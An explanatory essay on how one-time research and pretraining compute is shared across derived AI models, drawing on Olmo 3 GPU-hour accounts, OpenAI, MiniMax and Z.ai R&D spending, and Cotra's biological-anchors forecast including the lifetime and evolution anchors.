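# Sharing the Cost of Research and Pretraining Across Many AI Models

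## One-time costs, reuse and the forecasting question

Large AI models are expensive to make, but developers pay much of the cost only once. A company that wants a chatbot, a coding assistant and a model for mathematics runs experiments to choose a design, trains one general model, and then adapts that model to each use, usually at a much smaller extra cost. Economists call a cost that a producer pays once, regardless of how many units it makes, a one-time or fixed cost. The extra cost of making one more unit is the marginal cost.

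The split matters for forecasting AI. Some forecasters estimate how much calculation, or compute, it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy, and then estimate when a developer could pay for it. They have to decide whether the cost includes the years of experiments behind the system's design, or the earlier model from which the system starts. Forecasters first met this problem when considering evolution, which in a sense used an enormous amount of computation to arrive at the human brain. Every child since has benefited from that search without repeating it.

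Compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Developers often report GPU-hours instead. A GPU-hour is the use, for one hour, of one graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI training.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training a model means setting the billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that its behaviour depends on. Most companies keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly all of them for its Olmo 3 models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the work stage by stage.

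Before training a large model, researchers train small ones to compare architectures, mixtures of training data, and settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to one with 32 billion. Companies also generate synthetic training data and train whole models that they never release. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, all three companies they examined spent more on compute for this kind of work than for their final training runs.

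The next step is pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the training procedure adjusts its weights to predict the next token better. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of better material rich in mathematics and code. A short stage on long documents followed, so that the model could handle more text at once. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to answer a request.

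Post-training supplies that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers, and in preference tuning, it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards attempts that pass a check, such as a correct final answer. The Olmo team trained several kinds of model from one base. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero models, made for research, apply reinforcement learning directly to the base. Training the 32-billion-weight Think model from scratch took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The base took 47 of those days and post-training took 9.

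Some developers add distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes distillation as a step in producing a single model. The company first trained copies of the base model separately in mathematics, coding, instruction following and other fields, then trained one unified model to match these specialists. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later report from the company, treats fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation as the standard sequence, and attributes essentially all of that model's gains to better practice tasks and environments. Such tasks are also a one-time cost, since the next model can train on them too.

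The last step is copying the finished weights, a file that a developer can load onto as many servers as it can pay for. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* reports that frontier models commonly train on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running instance needs a few dozen. Once a model is trained, doubling the compute used to run it doubles the number of copies and roughly doubles the output. Each copy uses chips and electricity for as long as it runs but needs no further training.

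A derived model, unlike a copy, has different weights from the model it came from, so somebody had to pay for at least some further training. A million copies of Olmo 3 Think therefore count as one model here, while Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct count as two. Talk of "reusing" a model can obscure this difference, which affects the cost calculation.

### The basic account

Suppose that developers make N derived models from one body of research and one base model. The whole enterprise costs

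total = R + P + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N)

R is research: the experiments, failed runs and trial models that never become part of a released model. P is the pretraining of the base. Each m is the marginal cost of one derived model, given that the research and the base already exist. If every model carries an equal part of the shared costs, and m without a subscript stands for the average marginal cost, the share of one model is

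(R + P)/N + m

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the share approaches m, but the total rises with every model added.

Olmo 3 is a rare case in which outsiders can fill in the symbols. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, metered the whole project:

| Item | Symbol | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Development (experiments, failed runs, trial settings) | R | 6,849,712 |
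| Shared base, 7 billion weights | P | 246,513 |
| Shared base, 32 billion weights | P | 1,120,912 |
| 7B Think | m | 10,046 |
| 7B Instruct | m | 4,169 |
| 32B Think | m | 96,561 |
| 32B Instruct | m | 7,128 |

These entries total about 8.34 million GPU-hours. Split equally among the four derived models, that is 2.08 million each, of which only about 29,500 is average marginal compute. If the same research and base models had supported a hundred derived models with the same average marginal compute, each model's total would have been about 112,000 GPU-hours. With roughly 280 models, each one's share of the research and base models would equal its marginal compute.

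Assigning costs to P and R takes some judgment. P in the table covers more than pretraining, because the Think and Instruct models went through the same round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples before they branched, and Morrison and colleagues count that round as part of the base. The shared cost ends where the variants branch, wherever in the pipeline that happens. R is less clear-cut, because about 1.6 million of the development hours went into trial runs of fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and some of those trials presumably helped only one of the variants. The team also used about 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip to generate synthetic data. They list those hours separately because the two kinds of hour are not comparable, but the work still belongs in the account, most naturally in R.

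N is also less certain than it looks in the formula. The table has four derived models, but the Olmo 3 release also includes the RL-Zero family, and anyone can make more because the weights are public. A developer commits R and P without knowing how many models will share them.

The assumption that m is small holds for some models but not others. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours of pretraining, 12,000 of midtraining and 4,000 of post-training, so m is small for that model. It is much larger for Composer 2.5, a programming model that Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. For the previous version, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own additional training. If so,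 m was between five and six times P, and sharing the base among any number of other models could have cut the training bill by at most 15%. The figure comes from a company's product page, but it seems plausible given how much compute reinforcement learning now uses.

The symbols also need a common unit. GPU-hours and dollars measure how long a developer occupies chips, while FLOP measure the arithmetic the chips perform. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. A ratio of R to P in dollars is therefore likely to overstate the ratio in FLOP, the unit most forecasts use. Final runs have idle time too, though. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the GPUs that updated the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for the model to finish its attempts.

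### Another meaning of "amortized"

Spreading R and P over the models that use them is a form of amortization, but the "amortized cost" of an AI model usually refers to the depreciation of chips.

The standard example is *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). A developer that buys a cluster of GPUs for a training run still owns it afterwards, though it is worth less because better chips keep appearing. The paper therefore charges a training run only for the value the hardware loses during the run. It assumes that this value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves about 72% after the first year. A three-month run on new chips would be charged about 8% of their purchase price. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, although the hardware cost some $800 million to buy. Most of the difference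 is charged to the chips' other uses during their working life.

The method divides the cost of a machine among jobs, but it doesn't cover how to divide the cost of an experiment among models. In a separate calculation, Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of experiments by multiplying the compute of the final run by a factor of between 1.2 and 4. This factor covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, and brings GPT-4's hardware cost to about $90 million. They also call this result amortized, which is true of the chips, but the calculation assigns all of R to one model instead of spreading it over many.

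### From a cost to a date

A timeline model compares two curves to forecast when a developer could afford to train AI of a stated capability. The first is the compute requirement, the number of FLOP that training would take, which falls over the years as researchers find more efficient methods. The second is the compute the developer can afford, which is its budget multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and it rises. The forecast is the year in which the curves meet.

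As a hypothetical example, suppose the requirement today is 10³⁰ FLOP and the largest affordable run is 10²⁷ FLOP, a gap of three orders of magnitude. If affordable compute grows tenfold every two years, the gap closes in six years. If better methods also cut the requirement tenfold every four years, the gap closes in four years.

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this type at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in a draft report on "biological anchors", which are estimates of compute requirements based on brains and evolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, specifically enough to make the economy grow ten times faster than today. The forecast is based on a single trained AI model that would bring about this transition if many copies of it were in use. Cotra uses the date when the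 compute to train that one model becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives.

Cotra presented this as a proxy and named ways it could be wrong. Suitable data or training environments might lag behind the compute, which would make the true date later. Or a collection of specialised models might transform the economy before any single model could, which would make it earlier. Shared costs would matter most in that second case, since one body of research and one base model could serve the whole collection. Either way, the estimate is very uncertain, as Cotra's figures for the compute required span about 22 orders of magnitude.

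R and P enter through the requirement curve, and a forecaster can treat them in three ways.

The strictest approach counts all the research and pretraining toward the single system being forecast, so the requirement becomes R + P + m. No such system can exist until somebody has done the research and trained the base model, so on this view the forecast date should be no earlier than when a developer has the resources for all of it. The biological equivalent is to add the whole of evolution's search to the learning of a single lifetime.

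A forecaster can instead spread the one-time costs across the field. Many developers pay for research over many years, and many models use the results, so the transformative system bears only a share of these costs. If N models split them equally, the system's total cost is (R + P)/N + m. The forecaster then has to check separately that the field as a whole can afford the rest of the one-time costs.

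One can also leave out R and P and count only m, the training that the last developer in the chain has to add. Cursor was in roughly this position when it adopted Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had already paid for. This reasoning is sound for money already spent, but it doesn't cover discoveries that nobody has made yet.

A forecast can treat R and P differently. It could leave out R because the research was paid for long ago, but include P in full on the grounds that a transformative model will need a new and larger base model. The formula is also awkward to use for predicting dates, because R and P must be paid before the first derived model exists, whereas N counts every model that will ever share that cost, including those built years later.

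## How the biological anchors count evolution and a lifetime of learning

An adult human brain results from evolution's search for its design and from decades of learning, which each person has to do anew. In the notation above, R is the computation used by evolution's search and m is the computation used by a lifetime of learning. The usual estimates put R at about 10¹⁷ times m, so anyone who uses the brain to estimate how much computation AI needs has to decide which of the two to count.

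Cotra (2020) did the calculation both ways for 2020 architectures and algorithms in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI).

The report's unit is one trained model that runs in many copies, so the anchors count training once per model and add nothing for each copy. Every person needs a separate childhood because nobody can copy an adult brain, but a model would need its equivalent of a childhood only once, however many copies run.

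Cotra made six estimates and gave each a probability of being the right one to use. Under each estimate, the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower than the median shown below.

| Anchor | What it charges to the model | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning, with an allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
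| Genome | A search over something as compact as the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with examples lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The weights are judgments, and Cotra told Filan that most criticism of the draft was about the weights rather than the estimates.

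Even the neural network anchors include some of evolution's work. Cotra suspects that people learn new skills quickly because natural selection favoured quick learners. A model might have to acquire the same ability through training, and each training example might have to last as long as a generation, which is months or years. The long-horizon figure of 10³⁸ FLOP comes from this possibility. A forecaster who gave the evolution anchor no weight could therefore still be counting a good part of what evolution did as compute the model needs.

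### One lifetime

The lifetime anchor starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly one to ten operations each time a signal crosses a synapse. Cotra allows about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity. That gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

This was only about ten times the compute behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system, and would have cost $10 million at the report's optimistic rate of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

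The lifetime anchor counts computation only from birth, so it leaves out evolution's contribution. As Cotra explained to Filan, the assumption is that somebody can write down the algorithm by which a baby develops and learns, and then only has to run it.

Cotra doubted that 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough and moved the median up by about three orders of magnitude, a figure the report calls somewhat arbitrary. Most of the reasons concern how inefficient existing methods are. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Human-made objects also tend to cost between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much to manufacture as natural counterparts.

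One of the reasons, though, does concern evolution. Babies may be born with priors, or built-in expectations, about faces, the structure of language or how objects move. Researchers might need some trial and error to build such priors into a model, or the model might need extra training at the start to catch up. So the lifetime anchor includes a little of R, although the report doesn't include an estimate of how much of the factor of a thousand this accounts for.

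A further correction raised the median from about 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra argued that if a transformative model had cost only a few million dollars, some company would already have trained one. Cotra therefore ruled out any requirement below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. By 2022 Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's guide to the anchors. That is more than the unadjusted lifetime figure, and PaLM did not transform the economy. This is good evidence that one lifetime's compute was too little for the methods of 2022, but much weaker evidence that it would be too little for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child.

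### Six hundred million years

The evolution anchor charges the whole search to one model. Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 600 million years or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, by the amount of computation in all animals' nervous systems at a typical moment. For the typical animal the report uses the nematode, a tiny worm, and assumes that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second:

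10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10¹⁶ s × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Counting larger brains would not have changed the total much. The roughly seven billion people alive when Cotra wrote together performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, close to the figure for the worms. But there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history, whereas tiny animals have probably always been as numerous as they are now.

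Evolution's search of 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost 10²⁴ dollars at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or about ten billion years of the world's current economic output. The argument for counting this search anyway is that it produced the algorithm a baby learns with. Cotra told Filan that researchers might have to redo all of evolution's work in addition to the baby's learning. The total would then be 10⁴¹ + 10²⁴ FLOP, of which the baby's learning is a negligible part.

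Filan asked whether psychology could settle which anchor to use, since the question resembles the old dispute over how much of the mind is innate. Cotra thought the two questions were connected, but in a complicated way. Even if people learn nearly everything they know, evolution might have contributed a great deal by producing an unusually good way of learning.

Cotra gives several reasons to think that 10⁴¹ FLOP is more than researchers would need. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could support, and were probably far larger than an efficient search requires. Survival is a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still die by accident, and researchers could design cleaner tests. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than evolution did in one second, so if researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable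 as the first jellyfish-like animals.

Despite this, the report leaves the median at 10⁴¹ FLOP, partly because the count may be too low in other ways. It omits whatever came before true neurons, and for the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might take more compute than simulating the nervous system. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* instead starts from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun and converts it into FLOP at the efficiency of the human body or brain. This gives upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt call their work an unpolished draft, so the agreement is only weak evidence. They also hoped to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved, an issue the critic Nuño Sempere had raised, but made little progress.

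The genome anchor falls between these extremes. It assumes that researchers have to search for something like the genome but can search far more efficiently than natural selection did. The model has about 750 million weights, matching the number of bytes in the human genome, and trains on examples that each last between one and 32 years. In effect, the anchor includes R but assumes it is much smaller than evolution's search. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design so compact an architecture, and noted that cheap experiments along these lines should already have produced better results.

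Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the amount of compute in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough, and a 90% chance for the amount in the evolution estimate or less. The evolution anchor received the 10% difference, so it is mainly useful as an upper bound. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the whole method as a way to set bounds.

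### The researchers' own search

Human researchers also have to search for a design, and their experiments use compute. Cotra defines the 2020 requirement as the compute it would take to train the model if researchers had about two to five years to work out how. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said the analysis rests on a similar assumption, that if enough compute appeared today, researchers could work out within a few years how to train a transformative model with it.

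The compute for those years does not appear in the requirement. For the neural network and genome anchors, Cotra's formula amounts to

training FLOP = F × H × D

Here F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, and D is the number of examples, which the report estimates from the number of weights. All three describe one training run. The evolution anchor includes the compute for a search, but that search is the training run itself. Only the lifetime anchor includes anything like research compute, in its small allowance for trial and error.

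The budget side doesn't clearly include the experiments either. Epoch AI describes it as spending on training runs, capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP. When Filan asked what this spending referred to, Cotra conceded that the report left it somewhat ambiguous. Cotra had in mind what people would pay if they thought they had a good chance of building an extraordinary system. The model sets no compute aside for experiments, though this spending could be read as covering some. Most likely, the compute for two to five years of research is counted on neither side.

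The forecast assumes that better algorithms will halve the compute requirement every two or three years, but it doesn't count the compute used in the experiments that discover them. This omission is strange in a forecast that can count 600 million years of computation by worms toward a model's requirement. It may not change the numbers much, though. If experiments and failed runs brought the total to at most four times the compute of the final run, as Cottier and colleagues assumed for recent models, including them would raise the requirement by at most 0.6 orders of magnitude, against a range of about 22.

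A research success could have an effect far out of proportion to its cost, because it might change which anchor applies. Cotra gave Filan the example of a lifetime anchor with a 5% chance of working in 2020 and a 50% chance by 2080, once researchers had figured out how. The forecast instead holds the relative weights of the anchors fixed, partly because any schedule for changing them would have been made up.

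### Dividing evolution among its beneficiaries

A forecaster might feel that charging all of evolution to one model is unfair, since a great many brains have used the result. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every human who ever lived takes an equal share. Epoch AI puts that number at about 100 billion, or 10¹¹, so each person's share is

10⁴¹ FLOP ÷ 10¹¹ people = 10³⁰ FLOP

Even after this division, each person's share of evolution's search is a million times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a lifetime's learning. The two would be equal only if 10¹⁷ people had shared the search. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the division lowers the apparent price from 10²⁴ dollars to 10 trillion dollars, a sum that governments could at least imagine spending.

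The lower per-person figure has no bearing on when the first human brain could have appeared. The full 10⁴¹ FLOP of search came before that brain. The billions of births that followed lowered the average but did not make the first brain appear any earlier. If humanity had died out after a thousand people, the average would have been 10³⁸ FLOP per person, and the first brain would have appeared on the same date.

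The same holds for forecasts of transformative AI, which concern the first model. We can average the work over later models to judge whether it was a good investment or to estimate a fair price for its results, but the work still has to be done before the first model exists.

Developers don't have to repeat work that somebody has already finished if they can use the result. Evolution has already produced the human genome, which researchers can read and which would fit on an old USB stick. But nobody knows how to turn it into a learning algorithm for a computer. Cotra points out that researchers would have to understand how the genome directs the growth of a brain, or invent something equally effective without that understanding. How much of evolution's search they would have to repeat depends largely on how hard this is.

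### How many full training runs?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the answer could be almost none of it. Commenting online on Cotra's draft, Byrnes argued that the genome anchor is wrong to treat a whole human life as one example within a much longer training run. He would treat a life as a complete training run, with the adult brain's synapses corresponding to a trained model's weights. The genome then corresponds to what researchers choose before training begins, such as the architecture, the learning rule and the settings.

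In this analogy, evolution's search over genomes corresponds to researchers trying different designs, and the compute required depends on how many full-length runs they need. Byrnes guessed between 10 and 100 but admitted that the guess had no particular basis. At 10²⁴ FLOP each, the runs would total 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor, by comparison, amounts to 10¹⁷ lifetimes.

A later post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (Byrnes, 2021), went further and suggested that one or two full-length runs might be enough, along with many smaller studies. Byrnes used GPT-3 as the precedent, believing that OpenAI had trained the full model only once, after extrapolating its settings from smaller models. Developers might also be able to repair a run that went wrong instead of starting again.

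Byrnes also rejected the factor of a thousand by which Cotra multiplied a lifetime's compute. The estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second already expresses the brain's work in computer operations, so in Byrnes's view a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. The true factor might be well below one. For instance, a brain may use some thirty neurons to generate a steady rhythm, where a programmer could write one line of code for a sine wave. Byrnes thought it plausible (more than 25% likely) that training would cost less than $10 million.

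These conclusions depend on three assumptions that Byrnes adopts for the sake of argument and doesn't fully believe. They are that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people are capable of understanding this algorithm although nobody does yet, and that somebody will eventually work it out. Under these assumptions, Cotra's argument that a company would already have trained such a model doesn't apply, because no company could have used an undiscovered algorithm. But the assumptions also leave the discovery out of the calculation. The estimate of one or two runs covers only the work that remains after somebody has had the crucial idea, and finding that idea may be the most expensive part of R.

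In the comments on the post, Byrnes accepted that the number of runs depends on whether people can understand the algorithm. If they could not, developers would need an automated search through a large space of possible algorithms, and the compute requirement would be much less certain.

Jennifer Lin argues in a review of Cotra's report that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that contains one capable of general intelligence and that developers could also search efficiently. If so, an estimate that focuses on training a suitable architecture undercounts the search needed to find one.

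Such a search can grow quickly. If a design involved 20 independent choices with ten options each, there would be 10²⁰ combinations. If testing each one took a thousandth of a lifetime's compute, or 10²¹ FLOP, testing them all would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, the same as the evolution anchor. Researchers wouldn't test every combination, and results from small models let them discard most options early. But the number of serious candidates could be twenty or twenty million, and we can't tell which from the brain.

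The objection applies to the evolution anchor too. Natural selection worked with DNA and living cells, in which a small change to a genome often still produced a viable animal. Researchers who spent 10⁴¹ FLOP searching designs in which small changes less often produced something that worked might find nothing, so the anchor is a less reliable upper bound. Cotra's 10% probability that the requirements exceed the evolution anchor has to cover this possibility, and someone who took Lin's point seriously would probably increase that figure.

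Events since 2020 suggest that the search was smaller than this argument allows. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the report's forecast, centred on the 2050s, now seems implausibly late, and that most people who still expect distant dates think the current approach will fail. If they are wrong, developers may already have a good enough architecture, and most of the remaining R is experimental work for each new generation of models.

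## How much compute goes into research

Companies rarely publish what their experiments cost, but enough is now known about four developers to compare R, the research that never becomes part of a released model, with the final training runs, P plus all the m's. In each case the final runs took less than a quarter of the total. The three company figures below come from Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, and the Olmo 3 figure comes from Morrison and colleagues.

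| Developer | Research and final runs together | Share of final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.3 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

### OpenAI's bill for 2024

Epoch AI based the OpenAI estimate on press reports that the company spent $3 billion in 2024 on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). The reports also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's portion of a cost amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) $5 billion. Assuming three years instead would raise the total to $6 billion and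 lower the share of final runs to 8%.

The reports don't explain how OpenAI separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI added the two together and estimated the final runs itself. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoint of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million, or about four fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs. The 9.6% is therefore mostly an estimate of one run, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But even with all three inputs at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, or 24% of the R&D bill.

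The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the numbers for the last quarter of that year are projections.

### Two Chinese prospectuses

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu compared it with the compute behind the models the companies had released. Since the models' compute is in FLOP and the spending in dollars, they converted one into the other:

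cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. For most of the models, Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million. The same amount of arithmetic costs more in reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating text and achieve lower utilisation. At 10% utilisation, it would cost $5.6 million. Denain and Wu give the utilisation range for reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix.

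Companies pay to develop a model before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 releases.

They also had to avoid counting a base model twice. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the pretraining once and added only the extra training for the fine-tuned version. Otherwise, if a company released five versions of one base model, its pretraining would be counted five times, and the company's research would look like a smaller part of the total.

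To get error bars, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing utilisation, prices and uncertain FLOP counts at random from plausible ranges. Each repetition used one price and one utilisation level for all of a company's models, since these depend mostly on the market and the period, so errors in them don't average out across models. If the true rental price was $3 but the calculation used $1.50, every final run cost twice the estimate. The disclosed R&D bill stays the same, so the final runs' true share of it is also twice the estimate.

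The MiniMax result depends heavily on a video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million, which they considered reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The Z.ai share is, if anything, probably too high because the disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but not the company's own hardware.

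### Do followers spend less on research?

A company behind the frontier can read published papers, study the leaders' products or train on their outputs, so it should need fewer experiments of its own. Denain and Wu reasoned that final training runs should then take up a larger share of its R&D compute. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, so a large effect should be visible in a comparison of these companies.

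MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and it may be even weaker. MiniMax's higher share comes largely from Hailuo, and without Hailuo all three companies have shares of roughly 10% to 12%. The companies also differ in their products and in the years covered, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of following.

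Research's share of compute may also be the wrong measure. A follower that copies a good recipe could use less compute for its final run as well as for its experiments. If it used half as much for both, the share would stay the same, even though the company had avoided half the research. A better test would compare how much compute a leader and a follower each used to reach the same capability.

### Newer company filings

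Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more cases. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. The company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. R&D normally includes both experiments and final training runs, so we can use the split to roughly estimate R + P + m but not R alone.

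SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, discloses in its prospectus that Anthropic rents compute from it for $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. This figure helps in estimating Anthropic's compute bill, but not in working out which jobs run on the chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. An even split would put R&D at $8 billion, up from $5 billion the year before. Epoch AI still refers to its 2024 estimate for the division between research and final runs.

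### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The company figures all combine a reported total with an estimate of the final runs. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues measured both. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, though the share varied a great deal between stages:

| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
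| Midtraining and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are so large. The 32-billion-weight model alone took more than a million GPU-hours to pretrain, so repeating the run thirty times to compare settings would be impractical. A final preference-tuning run took only between 225 and 775 GPU-hours, so the team could try many candidates, and it used about 34 times as much compute on development as on the final runs. Development therefore made up 97.1% of preference-tuning compute, but this had little effect on the project's total because the whole stage used less than 1% of it.

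Adding training stages raises the overall share of compute used for development because each stage has its own choices of data and settings to test, while its final run is short. Morrison and colleagues count at least six development cycles in the Olmo 3 pipeline, compared with one in a pretraining-only pipeline. The team used 2.2 GPU-hours on development for every GPU-hour of final pretraining, and 20 for every GPU-hour of final runs in the later stages.

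The boundary between stages is a little uncertain because data mixing, which means choosing the proportions of web text, code and other material, is also needed for pretraining. If all the development hours listed under midtraining and data mixing belonged to pretraining, the development share for the two stages together would be about 79%. That would weaken the contrast between pretraining and the later stages, but the overall share would still be 82.2%.

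An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that development took about 50% of the compute for models with up to 13 billion weights and a pipeline focused on pretraining. The researchers attribute the rise since then to the extra stages. That explanation seems mostly right, although development also took a larger share of pretraining itself this time. If development's share of pretraining had stayed at 50%, the later stages would still have brought the Olmo 3 total to 78%.

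The 82.2% figure is based on GPU-hours and excludes synthetic data generation, but a measure based on energy can include it. The whole project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours of data-centre electricity, including 1.9 for the final runs. Development and data generation together accounted for 84% of the total.

### Why older estimates were lower

The standard estimate of research compute was far lower in 2024. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the final run's compute by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to estimate the total. This puts the final run's share at 25% to 83%, and only the MiniMax figure comes close to that range.

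The estimate was based on limited evidence. OpenAI had published smaller versions of GPT-3 that together used 14% as much compute as the main run, so work outside that run used at least that much. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model, about 63% of the compute went to smaller models, so the total was 2.7 times the final run. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. An estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure put experimentation at half the amount of training, though "training" included some further tuning and retraining. The upper limit of 4 was based on a judgment that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

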